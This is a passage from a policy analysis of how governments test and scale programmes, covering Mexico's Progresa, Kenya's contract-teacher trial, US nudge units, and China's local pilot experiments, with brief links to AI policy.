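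*Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?* (Parker and Vogl, 2023) estimates the effect of growing up with Progresa by comparing children young enough to benefit with slightly older ones, in areas that the programme had reached to different degrees. The estimated gains were about 1.4 school grades for women and 1.0 for men. As adults, the women also did better at work and had higher living standards. The men's gains were smaller and hard to distinguish from poor regions' general tendency to catch up. Because the areas were not assigned at random, the larger estimates are also less secure.

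### Why it grew

Progresa's launch depended on politics. President Ernesto Zedillo backed Levy, and the finance ministry took money from the ministries that had run the old subsidies, which objected strongly to losing them. Progresa got its own agency, whose head the president appointed. The agency paid families directly, bypassing the state governors, who had traditionally controlled much of the aid. To win the governors over, the government gave states and municipalities two-thirds of the budget of an older poverty programme. Levy told De La O Torres that the governors were happy with these crumbs.

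This arrangement also made scaling easier. Because a government agency had run Progresa from the start, it could expand the programme by adding villages. It did not have to take the programme over from a charity or a research team, a step at which successful pilots often fail.

Opposition parties in Congress suspected that Progresa was a way to buy votes. The government responded by publishing the rules for choosing families and making it a federal offence to use the programme for electoral purposes. It had also delayed the launch from January to August 1997, until after the midterm elections. In the 2000 presidential campaign, the opposition candidates began by denouncing the programme, while the ruling party's candidate promised early on to expand it. The opposition candidates had changed their minds by a month before the vote, and every party ended its campaign promising to expand Progresa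 in the countryside. The main evaluations had not yet come out, so the parties were probably responding more to families who received or wanted the money than to the research.

### Evidence as protection

Mexican presidents usually scrapped their predecessor's anti-poverty programme, even when both came from the same party, so Progresa's designers had good reason to fear the next government. According to Lustig's *Scholars Who Became Practitioners* (2011), José Gómez de León, Progresa's first director, believed that an evaluation by well-known foreign scholars would help the programme survive.

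Progresa faced a change of government in December 2000, when Vicente Fox became the first president from an opposition party in seventy years. His minister for social development was sceptical of the programme, and people expected her to replace it with something based on charity. Outgoing officials took the evaluation results directly to Fox, and the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank told him they thought well of the programme. Fox kept it and agreed to add 750,000 families and to extend the school grants to high school, as one of the evaluators had recommended. By the end of his term, the programme covered more than 4 million households.

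Of the 33 people Behrman asked, 25 said the evaluation had helped Progresa last. But many of them had worked on the programme or its evaluation. Behrman had been a paid evaluator, and Lustig had helped set up the evaluation and wrote newspaper columns defending the programme. These sources are well informed but not neutral about whether research matters.

Behrman also mentions a Bangladeshi programme, Food for Education, which a new government replaced in 2003 after ten years, even though IFPRI had found that it raised school enrolment. In Mexico, by contrast, the new president's party had already promised to expand Progresa, and the good results gave him a respectable reason to keep his predecessor's policy. The evaluation's influence is easiest to see in the programme's details, such as the high school grants.

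### Abolition

In February 2019 a new president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, abolished the programme, which then supported about 7 million households. Its main replacement was a set of school grants called Becas Benito Juárez. López Obrador said that middlemen had been taking part of the payments and that the programme had failed to reduce poverty in twenty years. In a 2025 working draft, *From Means-Tested to Universal Antipoverty Programs*, Aguilar, González-Téllez and colleagues could find no published government evidence for the corruption claims.

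The evidence that Progresa reduced poverty was weaker than the programme's fame suggested. IMCO (2019), a Mexican policy institute, judged that the evaluations had established short-term gains in health, schooling and nutrition, but that evidence on long-term effects and beneficiaries' job prospects was still lacking. According to the 2017 review, quoted by the Maryland Population Research Center, many studies still relied on the first few years of the original rural trial. Once the programme had spread to every state and more than 86,000 communities, researchers had few places left to use as a control group.

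Better evidence might not have saved it. In the same period the government abolished a nursery programme that had generally done well in its evaluations, a decision IMCO called inconsistent with the findings.

Kidd (2019), in *The demise of Mexico's Prospera programme*, blames the programme's end on its design. Most taxpayers paid for it but could not use it, and in 2016 it missed 55% of the households it was supposed to reach. Kidd argues that such a programme has too few defenders, whatever its results. The 2000 campaign counts against his argument, since the parties competed for recipients' votes. But the government did not restore the programme in 2019 when families who had lost their payments demonstrated.

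### What happened afterwards

Marquez-Padilla and colleagues used a national household survey to compare places where many families had been on the programme with places where few had, before and after it was abolished. They estimate that enrolment among boys aged 15 to 17 fell by 12 percentage points, and their employment rose by 8, in a place where every household had been on the programme compared with a place where none had. The estimated fall in enrolment for girls of the same age was 5 points, but it was not statistically significant. In the smallest communities nearly 60% of households were beneficiaries, which would imply a fall of about 7 points in boys' enrolment if the effect grows in proportion to coverage.

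Many of the boys went into construction, which paid young men as well as the alternatives did. Men who had finished high school did not earn clearly more until their early forties, so leaving school could look sensible to a teenager and still cost him a lot of income later.

The new grants did not make up for the loss because much of the money went to less deprived communities. Total spending was similar, but support fell by 65% in the poorest quarter of communities and more than doubled per household in the least deprived tenth. The replacement also dropped the health and food components and, according to the Mexican magazine Letras Libres (2022), left out the 15% of beneficiary households that had no school-age children.

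One possible advantage of the replacement was that, in some poor areas, every family with a child in a public school could get the new grant without a means test. Aguilar and colleagues estimate that this reduced primary school dropout by 0.76 percentage points relative to areas that kept the test, but a second method in the same draft found no significant effect.

The estimates of the damage cover only one transition between school years, because the pandemic closed schools in March 2020. They are still the best evidence that the programme was working in its last years, but they became available only after it had ended.

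### A slow problem

Rural poverty suited this kind of trial because children in the control villages left school in 1999 for much the same reasons as in 1998, and evaluators could see a change in enrolment within a school year. Waiting did some harm, since a child who dropped out in those 18 months might never have gone back, but the village could join later and get the same programme.

Even this problem changed over time. In the late 1990s the programme raised enrolment mainly in middle school, and more for girls than for boys. By 2019 most children of middle-school age were enrolled, girls had overtaken boys, and boys of high school age depended most on the money. A government still relying on the original trial would have focused on the wrong pupils, although it would have had twenty years to notice the change.

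A government might have far less time with AI than Mexico had with Progresa. Nearly six years passed between the peso crisis and the full results of the Progresa trial. The control villages' 18-month wait was by itself longer than the one year Eli Lifland estimates for the last stage of an AI race.

A random phase-in could still work for slower parts of the AI transition, such as a new benefit for displaced workers that a government cannot afford to start everywhere at once. Phasing in a rule against dangerous AI models this way would be reckless, because an accident at one company in the control group could harm everyone.

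## Kenya's contract teachers and US nudge units: what happens after a successful trial

Unlike Mexico with Progresa, Kenya tried to adopt a policy that another organisation had tested. A charity's trial in western Kenya had shown that teachers on short contracts could raise test scores, and in 2009 the government announced its own national programme. Economists then ran a second trial, partly to find out whether contract teachers would still raise scores when the government employed them.

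### One contract, two employers

Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003. By 2011 its roughly 20,000 schools were 61,000 teachers short of the official target of one teacher for every forty pupils, and the ministry had almost stopped adding permanent staff. Only three in ten third-graders could read a story in English or do simple division from the second-grade syllabus.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* that contract teachers looked like a good answer because they cost far less than permanent teachers and a school can decline to renew the contract of one who performs badly. In the earlier trial, pupils taught by a contract teacher for 19 months gained about 0.3 standard deviations in mathematics and literacy, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the range to a score better than about 62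 in every 100 pupils.

The new trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011 in 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers sorted the schools into similar groups of three and assigned them by drawing coloured balls from bags. Sixty-four schools could hire a contract teacher under the education ministry's management, 64 could hire one under World Vision Kenya, the local arm of an international charity, and 64 were the control group. Both employers offered the same contracts, and one team tested the pupils in every group.

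Scores in the charity's schools ended about 0.18 standard deviations above those in the control schools. The estimated gain in the ministry's schools was practically zero, at 0.02.

These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. The ministry's schools happened to start with somewhat higher scores, and Bold and colleagues corrected for that. Without the correction, the gains are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry, and neither is statistically significant. The correction is reasonable, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tampered with the draw. But even with the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the ministry's effect runs from about −0.16 to +0.20, which includes a gain as large as the charity's. The interval for the difference between the two employers just includes zero by one method and just excludes it by another. The ministry probably did worse, but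 the trial was too small to show that its teachers achieved nothing.

### Why the ministry did worse

The ministry did not seem to hire worse teachers. Its recruits had more education on average than the charity's. Two-thirds of the ministry's recruits were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37% at the charity's schools, but their pupils did no worse as a result.

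But the ministry was a less reliable employer. Its teachers waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two for the charity's. Pupils gained less where pay delays were longer, and if the delays caused this, the extra month accounts for about a third of the gap in pupils' gains between the two employers. The charity also visited more of its schools (96% against 85%) and kept its posts filled for longer.

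The other likely cause was a political fight. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued, demanded permanent jobs at union wages, and eventually called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent.

The teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but those who worked for the ministry could easily have believed they would be next. A teacher who expects a permanent job anyway has less reason to impress the school. In interviews after the trial, 38% of the ministry's teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. Pupils in the ministry's schools also gained less if their teacher had been in contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000, but there was no such pattern in the charity's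 schools. Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to this backlash.

That estimate is tentative because it relies on interviews with 111 teachers, whose contact with the union was not randomly assigned. But the explanation is plausible, and a charity's small trial could not have revealed the problem, because a union would not call a national strike over a few dozen temporary jobs.

### The version nobody had reason to choose

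Bold and colleagues also tested several versions of the programme to help the ministry design the national one. Some teachers earned $67 a month and others $121. Some schools hired their own teacher, while others got one chosen by officials or the charity. In half the schools, the management committee, which includes parents, received training in how to supervise the new teacher.

The ministry got its best results when it combined higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee. Scores in those schools rose by about half a standard deviation. Only four schools had this combination, so the estimate of the gain is unreliable, but the training seemed to help more generally.

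The national programme left out the training and used two-year contracts that could not be renewed, which removed the reward for good work. The trial version closest to the national programme had the worst results of any in the ministry's schools, though again only four schools tried it. The ministry could not have known this when it hired the 18,000 teachers, because the researchers did not test the pupils until a year later. Bold and colleagues say political pressure from outside the ministry forced the early start. Mexico also expanded Progresa before its results came in, but the programme it expanded was much the same as the one it was testing.

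Governments can take over a charity's programme successfully. Bold and colleagues mention the mass deworming campaigns that followed another Kenyan trial. In *Scaling up successfully*, Piper, Destefano and colleagues (2018) describe how Kenya turned earlier reading and arithmetic programmes into Tusome, a US-funded national literacy programme, even though they say the country has a long history of failing at the step after a pilot. Some policies are also easier to hand over than others, because a deworming tablet works the same way whoever gives it out, while a short contract motivates a teacher only if the teacher believes the employer will stick to it.

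### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice or information, such as a clearer letter or a reminder to pay a bill. Nudges should be among the easiest policies to scale, because they are cheap and rarely meet opposition. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that hundreds of organisations around the world adopted them after promising early trials.

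In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) checked whether the early promising results held up. They compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for government. The average nudge in the journals raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase. In the nudge units the average was 1.4 points, or 8.0%, according to the researchers' summary on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results.

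An official who relied on journal results would expect a letter sent to 1,000 people to produce 87 extra responses, but would get 14. At a dollar a letter, each extra response would cost about $71 instead of $11.50. The letter might still be worth sending to collect unpaid taxes, but not just to fill seats at a public meeting.

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Selective publication means that researchers mostly submit, or journals mostly print, trials with impressive results. Small samples make the problem worse because, as in the job-coaching example, the gains they detect tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a nudge really raises responses by 1.4 points from a starting level of 26%, about what the journal figures imply. A trial with 430 people in each group would need to find a gap of nearly 6 points,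 about four times the true effect, for the result to count as statistically significant.

Differences in the kinds of nudge account for most of the remaining gap. The comparison mostly shows that the published effects were too large. It doesn't show how much any one nudge weakens as it spreads, because the published studies and the nudge units' trials used different letters. Before releasing the results, DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect. Most guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right, according to a 2020 version of the paper. One likely reason is that they had seen the unsuccessful trials as well as the published ones.

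### Most cities did not use what they had tested

A government that has run a good trial still has to act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with one of the two nudge units, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. A typical trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one. The researchers needed a year, and about four exchanges with each department, to find out what had happened after the trials.

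These cities adopted a tested change after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), although they were well placed to use the results. Their own staff had helped design the letters, and lawyers and press officers had usually approved them before the trial began. The Behavioural Insights Team gave its advice for free and presented the findings in a short, plain report.

The result of a trial made surprisingly little difference to whether a city adopted the nudge. Cities adopted 30% of the nudges that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had shown no benefit or a negative effect. They were somewhat more likely to adopt a nudge if its effect was larger, and slightly more likely if the official who had worked on the trial was still in the job, but both patterns could be due to chance.

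Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when the trial only changed the wording of an existing message, but kept using a tested version in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when they had created the message for the trial. The gap was 55 percentage points, while researchers and practitioners had expected about 11.

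DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that organisational inertia was the main cause of the gap. If a letter already goes out every year, someone has the job of sending it and can paste in better wording. Once a trial ends, nobody has the job of sending a letter that was created for it. In every case where a city dropped a new message, it sent nothing in its place. The researchers also considered other explanations. Postage could not explain the gap, because it was about the same for emails. Better management alone could not explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials within the same city.

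Cities did seem to act on evidence when they already had a routine in place. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, they adopted 9 of the 10 with a significant benefit and 5 of the other 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that officials are much more willing to follow evidence when it means editing a document than when it means setting up a new task.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had, an average of 0.89 percentage points out of a possible 2.70. The true loss is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that the best-performing version in each trial would keep its measured effect, and luck tends to inflate the top result in any comparison.

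When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge, the officials ranked support from senior decision-makers first. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least useful. One explained that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, so they dropped it unless a manager expected it.

Some evidence from elsewhere supports this. Of 41 projects in poor countries funded by the US aid agency, those that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they were also cheaper. In Brazil, researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on tax reminder letters. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the session may have been much more persuasive for cities that already sent a letter, but another model fits the data about as well.

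This is a problem for anyone who, like Séb Krier, wants governments to handle AI by trial and error, because the method works only if they act on the results. It also matters for choosing who runs a pilot. A new payment for workers displaced by AI would probably be more likely to last if the existing unemployment office ran the trial than if a temporary team did. That extrapolates from letters to a much larger policy, but Kenya and Mexico also suggest that whoever runs a pilot should be able to keep running the programme.

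### Five ways an effect can shrink

The economist John List calls the loss of effect between a trial and a full programme a "voltage drop". He and Omar Al-Ubaydli trace it to five causes in *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024).

The original result may have been a fluke. An early study in Honolulu suggested that D.A.R.E., an American school programme against drugs, was effective, and the researchers put the risk of a false positive at 2%. The government expanded the programme, and later studies found that it did not work. Even a low risk in each trial can add up over many trials. Suppose governments test 100 ideas, of which ten work, in trials as weak as the job-coaching example, with a 27% chance of detecting a real effect. They would detect about three of the good ideas, and about two of the 90 useless ones would appear to succeed by chance. Nearly half of the apparent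 successes would be false.

The people in the trial may be unusual. The first households to join an energy-saving scheme tend to be those that care most about saving energy, so they respond more strongly than everyone else will. Officials can create a similar problem by choosing trial sites where the policy is likely to work well.

Conditions in the trial may also be unusual. Engineers designed a smart thermostat that was expected to produce large savings, but most customers undid the energy-saving settings. In Kenya, the ministry paid teachers late, which was normal in government employment but had not happened in the charity's earlier trial.

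Spillovers, which are effects on people outside the programme, can cancel out the gains. List helped test a $5 coupon for Uber passengers in Seattle. Passengers who received one took more rides, and the extra income covered the discount. When Uber offered the coupon to many more people, there were not enough drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and overall demand fell. Job coaching could fail in a similar way.

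The last cause is rising costs. Saudi Arabia has considered teaching Chinese to every schoolchild. A small trial could use the few qualified teachers who already live there, but a national programme would probably have to pay teachers to move from abroad.

The list is useful, but it does not fully fit the Kenyan and American cases. The teachers' union reacted to the size of the programme, which is more a political response than a spillover or an unusual condition. The American cities lost most of their potential gains because they did not send the letter again, a cause the list leaves out.

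### Testing the version that will actually run

Al-Ubaydli and List want researchers to ask, before they test an idea, why it would fail at scale. An ordinary trial compares no programme (A) with the best version of a programme (B). They would add an "option C", which VoxDev's *Ideas getting bigger and better* describes as a version that could realistically be scaled up. When List and his colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago Heights, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally work in that district, a few outstanding and the rest more typical, because no school system could fill thousands of classrooms with exceptional teachers.

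To guard against flukes, Al-Ubaydli and List want independent teams to repeat a trial before governments rely on it, and researchers to publish all their data. If the governments in the example above retested their five or so apparent successes in larger trials with 80% power, they would keep most of the good ideas, and a useless one would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of looking good again. Al-Ubaydli and List also want funders to require evaluators to consider all five causes.

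They admit that option C costs more, and they worry that as trials get more expensive, officials will avoid risk by giving the money to famous professors at elite universities. Thinking of realistic versions to test also takes work, and *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas* proposes that researchers use AI for this, with early education as the example.

There is little direct evidence that these remedies lead to better policy. Al-Ubaydli and List give examples, but they don't compare programmes that used option C with programmes that didn't. In *The Science of Using Science* (2019), Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind asked other researchers to measure how much each threat to scaling matters in practice. In *How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?* (2020), Al-Ubaydli, Lee and colleagues accepted that experiments would not deserve a more prominent role in policy until researchers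 understood scaling better.

The Kenyan trial is probably the best evidence that option C can reveal a problem. The charity's schools were option B and the ministry's were option C, and comparing them revealed a weakness that another charity-run trial would have missed. But the finding did not save the programme, because the ministry had already hired its teachers. The nudge units are firmer evidence for using large samples and reporting every result, which together produced a much more believable estimate than the journals had.

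### Why officials would rather not test

Aircraft makers spend about a third of their production costs on flight testing and evaluation. Airbus put its A380 through 47,500 test-flight cycles, two and a half times as many as one of these planes would fly in 25 years. Brookings uses the comparison to ask why governments test social policies so little. Part of its answer is that social programmes fail gradually, while planes crash. The politicians behind a failing programme can blame the economy or something else beyond their control, so they gain little from finding out early that it isn't working.

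Testing also takes time, and politicians have little of it. Kenya's government could announce 18,000 teaching jobs immediately, but it would have had to wait a year for test scores that might have helped it improve the programme. In AI policy, an official who dislikes a result could also dismiss it as out of date.

Some officials order evaluations and publicise only those that support what they already wanted. Brookings calls this "policy-based evidence". Researchers may go along with it if their next grant depends on staying on good terms with the officials whose policy they are evaluating.

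Outside help can make testing more attractive. The US cities got free advice from the Behavioural Insights Team, and dozens of their departments completed trials, although cities abandoned another 27 trials because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. Brookings suggests that international development banks should pay for policy trials in poorer countries. There is a good economic argument for this, because a government that runs a trial pays for it and risks embarrassment if the policy fails, while every other government can use the result for free. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

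Funding trials would not be enough to get governments to use the results, as the American cities showed. Before paying for a trial, a funder could require the government to name the office that would run the policy afterwards, set aside a budget for it, and state publicly what result would lead to expansion. An official who had agreed to all this could still ignore a good result, but would have to explain why.

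## China: national policy made from local experiments

China's central ministries have for decades turned successful trials into regular practice, a job that nobody had in most of the American cities. They usually try a major reform in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to adopt it nationwide. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang, in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), counted 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020, and just over half of the completed ones became national policy. Wang and Yang also found that policies looked much better in the trials than they later proved to be.

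### From point to surface

The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the best-known account of how the system works. Some experiments begin with local officials, who try an idea of their own, sometimes without permission, and look for a senior leader to protect it. Others begin with a ministry, which announces a trial and either names the places that will run it or invites volunteers. Officials call these places *shidian*, or trial points.

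The ministry issues general guidelines, and each trial point writes its own plan for carrying them out. If the ministry likes the results, it adds places in further waves and presents the most successful as models for others. Finally, the central government turns the policy into a national rule. The Chinese phrase for this sequence is "from point to surface". If the results disappoint, the ministry usually just stops adding places, without announcing a failure. The average experiment lasted a little over two years.

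The Communist Party first worked this way in the 1940s, when it was too weak to carry out land reform everywhere at once. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made it a standard method of economic reform in the 1980s and 1990s.

Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, calls the approach "foresighted tinkering". Leaders set broad long-term priorities and let local officials search for ways to meet them. He stresses that local officials cannot experiment freely, because their experiments rarely get far without support from senior officials, who can stop them at any time.

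Heilmann's account partly supports each side of the dispute over AI 2040. China's leaders never agreed on what state-owned industry should look like at the end of its reform, so they could not have written a detailed plan for it. In the mid-1980s they tried coordinated packages of reforms, which soon stalled. They kept experimenting piecemeal while the companies' debts grew. The large reforms came in bursts, after the Soviet collapse, during the Asian financial crisis and during talks on joining the World Trade Organization, and they drew on what officials had learned from the trials. Caleb Watney recommends a similar approach for AI, with experts preparing laws before a shock arrives. But Heilmann adds that fast growth in private business eased the pressure on the state sector and gave officials years to learn. Watney doubts officials will have that much time with AI.

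### Ten years of carbon trading

In a carbon market, companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and those that cut their emissions can sell spare permits to those that don't. In 2011, China's government chose seven places to try this: Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing, and the provinces of Guangdong and Hubei. Trading began in 2013. The national market opened in July 2021, after a single wave of trials, and at first covered only power generation.

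The government added steel, cement and aluminium to China's carbon market in 2025. The market now covers 3,680 large emitters and more than 65% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). The government wants it to cover all major industries by 2027.

Researchers still disagree about whether the seven pilots cut emissions. A study reported by the South China Morning Post in 2021 found that they did, even though permits were cheap and companies seldom traded them. *The Incremental Impact of China's Carbon Trading Pilots* (Lu, Pollitt and colleagues, 2023) found no reduction beyond what China's existing system of energy and carbon targets already achieved. *Empirical evaluation and mechanism analysis of domestic carbon trading pilot policies* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by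 Beijing's own climate management centre, estimated that emissions per unit of output fell by 21% but found no statistically significant effect on total emissions. *Heterogeneous responses to carbon pricing* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that industrial companies in Beijing cut their emissions while service companies hardly changed theirs.

All four studies came out after the national market opened. The pilots gave officials eight years of useful practice in running a carbon market. But the government expanded the policy before researchers had settled how much difference it made. It had also tested the policy in some of the most developed parts of the country.

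### Better-off places and ambitious officials

Wang and Yang wanted to know whether carbon trading was typical of China's policy trials. They collected 19,812 government documents that mentioned trial points or experimental zones, grouped them by policy, and recorded where and when each trial took place. Then they compared the trial sites with places that had not taken part.

In about 81% of the experiments, the sites were richer than the other places. If ministries had chosen sites by lottery, this would have been true of around half. China's main planning agency says sites should be "fairly representative", so the ministries were not following official advice.

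Wang and Yang found slightly more bias toward rich places in experiments run by a single ministry than in more complex ones that involved several. This counts against one innocent explanation for the bias, that complicated policies need capable local governments. The bias was also stronger when the ministry had not set a timetable for national adoption, which is when it had most to learn from a fair test.

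They attribute nearly half of the bias to careers and personal connections. The Communist Party decides which local leaders to promote. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22% higher chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one was not associated with any increase. City leaders with good prospects of promotion joined more experiments. Personal connections also affected where experiments took place. When a new minister had once worked full-time in a province, the ministry assigned that province about 29% more experiments.

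Local leaders also worked harder on a policy during its trial. Their governments spent about 5% more in the relevant part of the budget, and the increase was larger where the leader had better prospects of promotion. When the same policies went national, places that had not taken part in the trials did not raise their spending in this way.

### How a good result misleads

Suppose a country has 100 counties of equal size, 20 rich and 80 poor. A scheme to help farmers sell their crops online costs ¥150 a year per household. It raises a household's yearly income by ¥500 in the rich counties, which have good roads, and by ¥50 in the poor ones. The average gain across the country is

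0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 50 = ¥140

so the scheme costs slightly more than it is worth.

The government tries the scheme in five rich counties. The county leaders hope to be promoted, so they pay for extra delivery vans, which adds another ¥200 to each household's income. The trial therefore shows a gain of ¥700, more than four times the official cost, and the government adopts the scheme everywhere.

If the government had corrected only one of the two errors, the scheme would still have looked worthwhile. A trial in rich counties with normal budgets would have shown a gain of ¥500, and a trial in a typical mix of counties with extra vans would have shown a gain of ¥340. Correcting both errors would have shown that the scheme loses money on average. If the government had also looked at rich and poor counties separately, it would have seen that the scheme was well worth running in the rich ones.

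That last step matters. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) simulated decisions about a programme for migrants, using data from countries including Bangladesh and Pakistan. Policymakers did very badly when they took results from heavily biased sites at face value. They also did poorly, in some cases hardly better, when they chose sites at random and applied the average result everywhere.

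### What happened when policies went national

China's government does not seem to correct fully for either error. Wang and Yang tested this using chance events unrelated to a policy's quality. If a trial county's income from land sales doubled in a year because of interest rates and the local terrain, the policy's chance of being adopted nationally rose by 2.9 percentage points. The chance also rose when a more ambitious leader happened to take over a trial city partway through the trial. The ministries apparently credited the policy with some of the results of the extra money and effort.

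Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than in the trial sites. Biased site selection and extra effort may not explain the whole drop, since Kenya's contract teachers and the American nudges became much less effective when scaled up for other reasons. Counties that resembled the trial sites gained more than the rest, so the system probably favours policies that suit richer regions.

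The estimates come from the 2021 working paper. The version of *Policy Experimentation in China* published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang, 2025) kept the main conclusions. These conclusions do not show that China would have done better without experiments. A government that adopts policies without testing them also makes mistakes, and Wang and Yang did not compare the two approaches.

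### A reform that never went national

One long experiment shows what a government can learn by extending a trial to less favourable places. In the early 2000s, China began letting some counties bypass their city government and deal with the provincial government over money. Over more than a decade, the trial reached 1,246 counties in more than ten waves.

The first counties in the trial were much richer than the rest, but by 2007 the counties being added were poorer than average. Richer counties grew faster after the reform, while poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out if the government had extended the reform to the whole country. The trial ended in 2015 without a national rollout.

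It isn't clear that the government stopped because of these results. But if it had extended the reform nationwide after the first wave, as it did with carbon trading, it would probably have harmed many counties. The later waves took years, and officials could have learned how the reform affected poor counties much sooner by including some at the start.

### Why a government might accept some bias

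A ministry may run a trial to find a workable version of a policy before it tries to measure its average effect. In 2017, China began a trial of insurance against farming catastrophes. The trial eventually involved 14 provinces but never went national. The ministries left important details to local governments, including which farmers counted as large enough to qualify and how to introduce the insurance to them. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) argues that choosing favourable sites can make sense in such cases, because the central government wants capable local officials to work out the details.

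Experiments can also win support for a reform. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) describes how trials in state-owned companies changed the habits of managers and officials and weakened the interests that opposed reform. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (Zhu and Wang, 2023) argues that Chinese leaders also use trials to build public agreement on controversial social policies. Reformers therefore have a reason to start where a reform will probably work, because one that fails in its first county may never be tried again.

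The economic record gives this defence some weight. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, credits experiments with far-reaching change despite strong political opposition. They worked best where powerful people could profit from new private and foreign business. They largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the Chinese method to design help for workers displaced by AI, since few powerful people stand to profit from such help.

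Wang and Yang tested whether the choice of sites could be justified if the government wanted not only to learn but also to persuade doubters or get good results during the trial itself. In their simulations, fewer than 5% of the best designs notably favoured rich places, even when the government cared only about expected results. The real experiments were far more skewed towards rich places.

To get most of the political benefit without misleading itself, a government could start with pilots in a few promising places to work out the design and win supporters. It could then run a second wave in typical places with ordinary budgets before deciding on national policy.

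### More orders and fewer ideas

The system has changed since Xi Jinping came to power. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and fell by almost half by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced more than 115,000 policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policies started with local governments, and Beijing eventually adopted nearly a quarter of those. After 2013, local governments spent more of their effort on central policies and became twice as likely to copy central instructions word for word.

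Promotion incentives explain part of the change. Before 2013, officials who introduced more new policies had better chances of promotion. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials gained instead by carrying out central orders quickly and thoroughly. Some of these orders were poorly suited to local conditions. For example, provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not pay for themselves. Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs of the shift outweighed its benefits by more than four to one, though they measured this only for industrial policies.

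Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe a different sequence for the Xi era. The central government first publishes a document that sets the direction. Local governments then write policies to match and report back on their experience. Local officials still influence how the government carries out a policy, but have less say over whether it is a good idea.

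### Pilot zones for AI

China has had national AI pilot zones since 2019, when its science ministry chose Beijing as the first. The ministry planned about twenty zones by 2023 and had approved 18 by the end of 2021, including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. It asked the zones to try new uses of AI, test policies, study AI's effects on society and produce methods that other places could copy. To qualify, a city needed strong universities, an established AI industry and a local government ready to support it.

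Economists have evaluated these zones, typically by comparing companies in the pilot cities with companies elsewhere, before and after the ministry named each city, to estimate the effect on patents or productivity. The comparison is doubtful because the ministry chose cities where AI was already doing well. A rise in patents also would not show whether a government's safety rules work.

The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 looks more like the sequence that Tsai and Lin describe. It sets adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It tells local governments to adapt the plan to their own conditions and calls for successful examples to spread. Local officials can therefore experiment with how to use AI in a hospital or a factory, but the central government has already decided that AI should spread quickly. An official who found good reasons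 to go slower would have little to gain by reporting them.

### What a democracy could copy

US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. American states have more freedom than Chinese provinces, and Washington can't promote a governor for running a successful trial. Governors therefore have one less reason to rig the results, although those who want to be president still have reason to advertise success.

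Economic theory predicts too few policy experiments in a federal system, because states, like national governments, are tempted to wait for someone else to go first. Wang and Yang suggest that China may have too many, because local leaders compete to be noticed.

The American states that adopt policies first are also more typical. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied more than 700 state policies and found that larger and richer states were only slightly more likely to adopt a policy early. They also found that states mostly copied their neighbours before 2000, but have since mostly copied states with similar politics. A state that ignores good results from states run by the other party benefits little from their experiments.

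A democracy could not easily copy the promotion system that motivates Chinese officials, and it probably shouldn't want to. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) points out that local officials in China's trial points were allowed to reform but not to leave things as they were. Together with the hope of promotion, this gave them a strong reason to find out what worked, but also a reason to make their own trial look good.

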